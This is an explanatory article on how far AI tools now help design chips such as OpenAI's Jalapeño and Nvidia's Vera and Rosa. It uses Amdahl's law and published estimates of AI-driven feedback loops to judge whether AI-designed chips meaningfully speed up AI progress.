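Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which reached customers in 2026, is a useful comparison because Nvidia finished designing it only a month before OpenAI finished designing Jalapeño. Both chips use TSMC's 3-nanometre-class N3P process, and their compute dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) are similar in size.

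| | VerCore | Tokyo processor | Jalapeño | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.003 mm² without caches | Part of one FPGA | One compute die, near the maximum size | Two compute dies of similar size |
| Process | Academic 7 nm kit | Ready-made FPGA | TSMC N3P | TSMC N3P |
| Novelty | Textbook pipeline | New combination of known techniques | New architecture for running AI models | New generation of an existing line |
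| AI's role | Everything after the requirements | Detailed design under supervision | Parts of the design | No full account |
| Correcting a mistake | Run the agent again | Rebuild in under half an hour | New masks and months of waiting | New masks and months of waiting |

Nearly 290,000 copies of VerCore would fit in the area of an H100. But a GPU contains many copies of the same blocks, so size alone may not be the main obstacle. Krishna and colleagues say that their agent also fixed bugs and timing problems in a much more complicated processor with a 13-stage pipeline, and that it handles millions of lines of Verilog without particular difficulty. They give no figures, and repairing an existing design is easier than creating one.

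VerCore was also easy to get right because its design is familiar. Engineers have been building five-stage processors since the 1980s, and the models' training data probably includes many examples. Krishna and colleagues note that the agent essentially rediscovered a feature of the original MIPS processor.

Jalapeño's architecture is new, but OpenAI avoided some of the difficulties of designing a GPU. The chip is designed to run AI models, not to train them. It also doesn't have to support older software, as Shan and colleagues point out, so its designers could start afresh. Nvidia's customers expect a new GPU to run programs they wrote for earlier ones, so the company can't drop a feature just because it is hard to verify.

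Mistakes are far more expensive on a large chip. Krishna and colleagues write that one tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars and that bringing a leading-edge chip to market costs well over $400 million. OpenAI waited about six months between tape-out and the first samples of Jalapeño, so a serious bug could have delayed the chip by about as long. Even a successful first chip can be improved. By August, a second version of Jalapeño, with about 25% better performance per watt, was already in the factory.

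### Which stages still need people?

People still have to decide what to build. For example, OpenAI could have made separate chips for reading a user's prompt and for writing the answer, because the two tasks need different amounts of computing power and memory bandwidth. It chose one design for both, since the balance between the tasks keeps changing and a fixed mix of chips could become inefficient. A simulator can compare the two options for a given workload, but it can't determine what customers will want in three years. The company has to forecast that itself and decide how much money to risk on the forecast.

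People also write the specification and judge whether the tests cover it. AI can help with both, but a design can look better than it is when the requirements or tests are incomplete, so someone who knows what the chip is for has to notice what is missing. The missing features in OpenAI's tests and the slowdown at round 238 are examples of this problem.

Physical design is harder to assess. Software already places and routes most of a chip, and Verkor's agent ran such tools without help on a tiny processor. But on Jalapeño, OpenAI gave most of this work to Broadcom, which has long experience with TSMC's processes. That choice may reflect what was practical in 2025 more than a lasting limit of AI. OpenAI and Synopsys are now training a model called GPT-Synopsys to use professional design tools as an engineer would.

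Final approval will probably stay with people the longest, even if agents become better at finding bugs, because someone has to take responsibility for spending tens of millions of dollars on a tape-out. Agents could still make that decision easier by giving engineers better evidence that the design works.

### What the startups promise

Verkor expects teams that use its agent to finish the most complex chips in three to six months instead of 18 to 36. Cognichip and Ricursive Intelligence are also working on AI for chip design. These companies have products to sell or investors to persuade, so such forecasts need more support than a demonstration on a small processor.

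Verkor's forecast means making the whole process six times as fast, so the work that AI can't speed up would have to fit into a sixth of the current schedule. Even if the agents did everything else instantly, people on a two-year project would have only four months to agree on the architecture, review the results, negotiate with suppliers and approve the tape-out.

Krishna and colleagues write that experienced architects will remain critical for guiding systems like theirs, and that teams of 100 or more could explore many designs at once instead of working on a single one. This goal is more modest than Dally's ski trip, because an architect would still have to be there to tell the agent when it was heading in the wrong direction.

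## Do AI-designed chips speed up the AI that designs them?

They do, but so far the effect is small and slow. Google and OpenAI use AI models to improve the chips that will run later models, and Nvidia uses one of its own processors to help design the next. But a new chip takes about two years to go from the start of design to a data centre, and AI design tools can shorten only part of that time. Better software can run on existing chips much sooner.

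### Better chips and sooner chips

Better chips provide more computing power to train better models, which help engineers design the next chips. AI can improve the design itself, so that each chip does more work for its size or energy, as PrefixRL does with adders. It can also shorten the design process so that the chip arrives sooner, which is mainly what NVCell does. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* credits AlphaChip with both effects, though outside tests found little general advantage.

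The rate at which GPUs improve can be used to compare the benefit of getting a chip sooner with that of making it faster. According to the summary of Dally's Singapore talk, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Nvidia's GPUs became 5,000 times as fast in 12 years, or roughly doubled in speed every year. At that rate, getting a chip 4.5 months sooner is worth about as much as making it 30% faster, because 2^(4.5/12) is 1.30. *GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) cites an analysis in which the value of a GPU's work falls by 70 to 80% in two years. Yearly doubling would imply a fall of 75%, which is within that range.

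By the same measure, AI's contribution to chip quality still looks modest. OpenAI's models improved blocks of an AMD GPU by up to 14%. A 14% improvement across a whole GPU would equal a little over two months of normal progress. Most of Nvidia's 5,000-fold gain came from shorter number formats and more complex instructions, not from tools like NVCell or PrefixRL.

A shorter design process doesn't necessarily make new chips come out more often, because companies work on several generations at once. If every chip takes two years to design and a new project starts each year, a new chip comes out each year. Cutting the design time to one year wouldn't change that unless the company also started projects more often. It would still help the architects, who could wait longer before deciding what the chip should be good at.

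### How Vera helps design Rosa

In July 2026 Nvidia announced that it was running its chip design software on Vera, a CPU it designed itself. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026) reports that the announcement came at the Design Automation Conference in Long Beach, California. Nvidia's engineers are using Vera to simulate, verify and lay out future CPUs and GPUs, including Vera's successor, Rosa, which Burt reports is due in 2028. Nvidia calls this a "continuous feedback loop".

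Much of this software runs on CPUs because it needs fast individual cores. A simulator often can't calculate the next state of a circuit until it has finished the current one, so adding more cores may not make a single simulation much faster.

In Nvidia's early tests, Cadence's formal verification tool Jasper and Synopsys's simulator VCS ran up to 1.5 times as fast on selected workloads. At that speed, a 12-hour simulation would take eight hours. Burt reports that the comparison was with AMD's Epyc processors. According to ChannelLife, Nvidia did not disclose the full range of workloads it tested. The average gain could therefore be much smaller.

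The result is good evidence that a new chip can speed up some of the work on its successor. Computers have helped to design computers for decades, though, and the result isn't really evidence about AI. Vera would run the simulator just as fast if people did all the design work, and Nvidia hasn't said how much AI contributed to Vera.

Vera may matter more for AI as agents take over more of the design work. An agent usually needs the result of one simulation before it can choose the next step, so it may spend far more time waiting for results than running its model. NVIDIA makes a similar argument for using Vera with agents in general, because the CPU runs the tools that the model calls.

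### What Google and OpenAI report

Google has the clearest example of AI changing the hardware it runs on. AlphaEvolve is a coding agent based on Google's Gemini models. The models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the basis for further proposals. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes how the agent rewrote the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit in a Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) to remove unneeded bits. Google checked that the circuit still worked and included the change in an upcoming TPU. Google trains Gemini on TPUs, so a Gemini-based agent improved the kind of chip that later Gemini models will use.

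The change probably made little difference, because Google's synthesis software independently found the same saving later in the design process. It mainly showed that an agent could safely change a circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the agent a regular tool for optimising the next generation of TPUs. Dean said that it had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google put it directly into the chip, and he described the work as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". Google gives no figure for the circuit's effect on speed, area or power, though his description suggests a bigger change than removing a few bits. The agent also took two days to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, whereas similar work had previously taken people months.

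Google says AlphaEvolve's improved method of assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, and its faster matrix multiplication routine cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These software gains are small too, but they apply to chips that Google already owns.

OpenAI describes a longer cycle that it calls a flywheel. It says efficient infrastructure makes models cheaper to train and run, which leads to better models and products. The products bring in more customers and revenue, and the company spends some of that revenue on the next generation of infrastructure. OpenAI's models also helped design the Jalapeño chip, which reached tape-out in nine months by the company's count. By June 2026, engineering samples of the chip were running GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark in the lab, a coding model of the kind that can help design chips.

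However, most of OpenAI's flywheel would work with any good chip, including one designed entirely by people. Jalapeño isn't for training, so it could help train new models only by freeing up GPUs. Cheaper computing would also let OpenAI run more agents on the design of its next chip. OpenAI has not published an estimate of either effect.

### How much time does a faster tool save?

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. Suppose that a job takes one unit of time, and a new tool makes a fraction f of it s times as fast. That part now takes f/s, and the rest still takes 1 − f. The whole job therefore speeds up by

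speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law. Even if s is enormous, the speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − f).

In an illustrative 24-month chip project, verification takes nine months and doesn't overlap with other work, so f is 9/24, or 0.375. If AI makes verification twice as fast, that stage shrinks to 4.5 months and the project to 19.5, an overall speedup of 24/19.5, or 1.23. If verification took no time, the project would still take 15 months, a speedup of 1.6.

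Vera's 1.5-times speedup would save three months if it applied to the entire nine-month stage. But engineers also spend part of that time writing tests and working out why they failed. If they spent only three months waiting for the computer, Vera would cut that wait to two months and the project from 24 months to 23.

The AlphaEvolve agent, for example, sped up a matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini by 23%, but total training time fell by only 1%. By Amdahl's law, the routine must have taken about 5% of the training time, so even making it infinitely fast would have saved only that 5%.

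The formula assumes that the parts of a job follow one another. Some chip design tasks run side by side, and speeding up one of those saves time only if other work is waiting for it. Suppose engineers will be ready to start laying out the chip after 12 months. If eight people start porting the cell library at the beginning of the project and take ten months, they finish two months before it is needed. Doing the job overnight would save labour but would not get the chip finished any sooner.

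The result changes if the manufacturer settles its design rules late. If the port can't begin until the end of month six, a manual port finishes at the end of month 16 and delays chip layout by four months. An overnight port would avoid that delay. Working out how often NVCell makes a chip arrive sooner would require Nvidia's actual schedule.

### From finished design to data centre

Even if AI could design a chip instantly, making the chip would still take months. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dean said that designing a chip took roughly 18 months and that TSMC then needed about four months to make it. He said manufacturing took three to five months for the most advanced processes and was getting longer because the chips have more metal layers.

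With Dean's figures of 18 and four months, the whole process takes 22 months:

| Design time | Manufacturing time | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 4 months | 22 months | 1 |
| 9 months | 4 months | 13 months | 1.7 |
| 2 months | 4 months | 6 months | 3.7 |
| None | 4 months | 4 months | 5.5 |

These totals don't include installation. In a February 2026 interview with the podcast Latent Space, Dean said that a chip design started today "might take two years before it even lands in a data center". The chip then has to stay useful for three to five years, so its designers have to guess what AI models will need two to six years ahead. Google can sometimes add a small change to its next TPU, but bigger changes usually have to wait for the one after that.

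Dean hopes AI can make manufacturing the longest part of developing a chip. A few people would guide an automated search for a good design, instead of 150 people working for up to 18 months. Designers would then have to predict only six to nine months ahead, and it would also become practical to design more specialised chips.

A better chip design adds little computing power until factories have made many of the chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates, from the growth of Nvidia's AI chip revenue, that factories need about 12 months to produce as many AI chips as already exist. If the new chips were twice as fast as the old ones, total computing power would triple in that year. It would have doubled with the old design, so the better design adds 50%. A design that is 14% better would add only 7% in the first year. An AI company could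 benefit sooner by using more of the new chips for its most important training runs.

AI is also helping factories, though there is less evidence that it increases their output. In June 2026 Nvidia announced that TSMC was using its GPUs to schedule production, control manufacturing steps and find defects. According to the announcement, *NVIDIA and TSMC Bring AI Into Fabs to Advance Semiconductor Design* (on Design & Reuse), GPUs improve the cost-effectiveness or turnaround time of computational lithography, the calculation of mask patterns that will print correctly, by 20 to 50% compared with CPUs. This speeds up mask preparation but not the months of wafer processing that follow. For the factory as a whole, Nvidia mentions only "notable improvements" in productivity.

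Lockwood estimates that powering a gigawatt of GPUs costs about $850 million a year, which is small compared with the revenue they can bring in. Getting enough power to one place is more often the problem than its cost. Companies can partly avoid this by spreading the work across several sites, and Dean told Patel that Google already trains models across several metropolitan areas. Where power is limited, a more energy-efficient chip is especially valuable because it does more work in the same data centre.

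Better arithmetic circuits alone won't save much of that energy, because fetching data from external memory takes about 1,000 times as much energy as a four-bit operation. If the chip uses the data 100 times after fetching it, then by Dally's figures each operation takes 10 femtojoules for the arithmetic and 100 for the fetching. A circuit that needed 25% less energy would reduce the total by only 2.3%. Dally expects more from stacked memory, which he said could provide about ten times the bandwidth with less energy per bit, according to Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI*.

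Memory can also be hard to get. Lockwood notes that memory prices had risen by March 2026. A November 2026 post on NVIDIA's *Vera CPU* page calls high bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in most AI chips, the "most contested" kind of memory in an AI data centre. Even a perfect GPU layout produced by an AI tool would not increase the supply of this memory.

### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues, writing for the research institute Forethought, distinguish three ways AI could speed up its own development. AI can improve its software, including training methods and data. It can improve chip technology, so the same number of factories produces better chips. And it can increase chip production, with robots building and running more factories.

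They measure progress in effective compute, which counts both the amount of computing and how efficiently the software uses it. Doubling the software's efficiency is equivalent to doubling the number of chips. These are their estimates for each loop:

| Loop | Work that AI would take over | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
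| Software | All research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a model | About 50% | About 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | All research and design at companies like Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to update factories and make the chips | About 65% | About 10^6 times |
| Chip production | All work on building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 10^5 times, using energy available on Earth |

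Davidson and colleagues think acceleration is more likely if the loops work together. They give software and chip technology combined about a 75% chance of accelerating, and all three loops about 90%. They call these numbers very rough, and the estimates leave out possible obstacles such as regulation and war. They published their companion paper, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, as a research note for feedback.

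NVCell, PrefixRL and AlphaEvolve's TPU circuits all belong to the fastest part of the chip technology loop, because a factory can often start making a new chip design without changing its equipment. An improvement to ASML's lithography machines takes much longer to have an effect, because someone has to build and install the new machines first.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research before chip research. Software research takes place entirely on computers, and AI companies have plenty of data on their own work. Much of the knowledge behind chip manufacturing passes from experienced researchers to their apprentices, and testing an idea often requires physical experiments. Chip design is probably easier to automate than chip manufacturing because most of it already happens in software.

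### When does progress accelerate?

In this theory, the answer depends on how much additional research improves the technology. Let r be the number of times performance doubles when the total amount of research doubles. If AI does all the research, better performance also means more research capacity. The next doubling of research takes twice as much work as the last, but there is 2^r times as much capacity to do it. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

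2 / 2^r = 2^(1 − r)

If r is 1, each doubling takes as long as the one before. Davidson and colleagues cite a central estimate of 1.2 for software, which would mean each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. The estimate ranges from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, each doubling would take 52% longer than the last, so progress would slow down.

For chip technology, r seems to be much higher. Historically, each doubling of hardware research has led to about five doublings in computing power per dollar. With an r of 5, each doubling of research would take a sixteenth as long as the previous one. This is the strongest argument for acceleration through chips. Davidson and colleagues expect r to be lower in the future, partly because AI would at first supply only the thinking and not the laboratories, but they still think it is probably above 1.

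The formula leaves out manufacturing time, though. If one doubling of research took 16 months, the next would take one month, and the one after that about two days. No factory can make a new chip in a month, so researchers would have to do most of that work on existing chips. Hardware could still improve in large steps, but the steps would have to be further apart than in the formula.

Past returns may also be a poor guide to future ones. Chipmakers used to get large gains from shrinking transistors, but imec expects the distance between gate strips to fall only slightly over the coming nodes. Nvidia also gained a lot by moving from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers, and it can't repeat that eightfold cut. Davidson and colleagues estimate that current chip technology has room for about a hundredfold improvement, which GPUs would use up in less than seven years if their performance kept doubling every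 year. A further 10,000-fold improvement would require new kinds of chips that approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires for ordinary computation.

### The case for acceleration and the case for bottlenecks

People who expect acceleration can accept that new hardware is slow to arrive, but they point out that AI companies can keep making progress while they wait. Patel suggested in the interview that a factory could make new chips while a company trained its next model, since both take several months, and Dean agreed that this was possible. Companies can also run new algorithms on the chips they already have.

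Software alone could speed up AI progress considerably. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Davidson estimated in 2025 that AI doing AI research would most likely compress three years of progress into one, and might compress as many as ten. The resulting models would be better at designing chips, and the new chips would create more room for software improvements. Davidson and colleagues also expect AI to shorten production delays, for example by finding quicker ways to build factories. They cite fruit flies, whose numbers can double in about a day, as evidence that nature can copy something like a computer very quickly. But they acknowledge that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and that a general-purpose chip may take longer to make.

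Current evidence favors those who expect bottlenecks. The high estimates for chip technology assume that AI has taken over all research at Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and similar companies. In 2026, AI helps with parts of chip design, but people still choose the architecture and check the result. Until AI can do nearly all of the work, the parts that people still do will limit the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes.

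Some experiments are also hard to speed up. Noam Shazeer, a Google researcher who took part in the interview with Dean, said that the largest training runs are effectively one-off experiments. Researchers can test ideas quickly on small models, but Shazeer estimated that about half of the promising ones fail to work together. Dean pointed out that more and better chips would help, but those chips are also slow to arrive.

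The feedback from today's chip improvements is also weak. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a jump in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has required about 1,000 times as much effective compute. Making every AI chip 14% better would provide about 2% of such a jump. The next model would be slightly better at designing chips, but probably not noticeably.

Hardware gains also compound more slowly than software gains because each hardware cycle takes longer. In two years, a company can complete one hardware cycle or eight three-month software cycles. If each cycle brought a 10% improvement, the hardware would improve by 10% and the software by 114%. A new GPU usually brings much more than a 10% improvement, but most of that gain would come without AI's help.

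Davidson and colleagues describe a "bumpy" scenario that accounts for both sides' arguments. Software research speeds up sharply, then slows after raising effective compute about a thousandfold. Further progress depends on chips and factories, so it is slow at first and becomes very fast only later. In this scenario, AI chip design would matter most after the easier software gains had run out.

Google's published results are at least consistent with that scenario, since they include measured gains from AI-written software but none from AI-designed circuits. A faster design process could change that. If AI cut design time to two months, as in the table above, Google could get a new chip in about six months instead of 22. No company has reported anything close to that for a leading AI chip, and Rosa, which Nvidia is designing with Vera's help, is not due until 2028.
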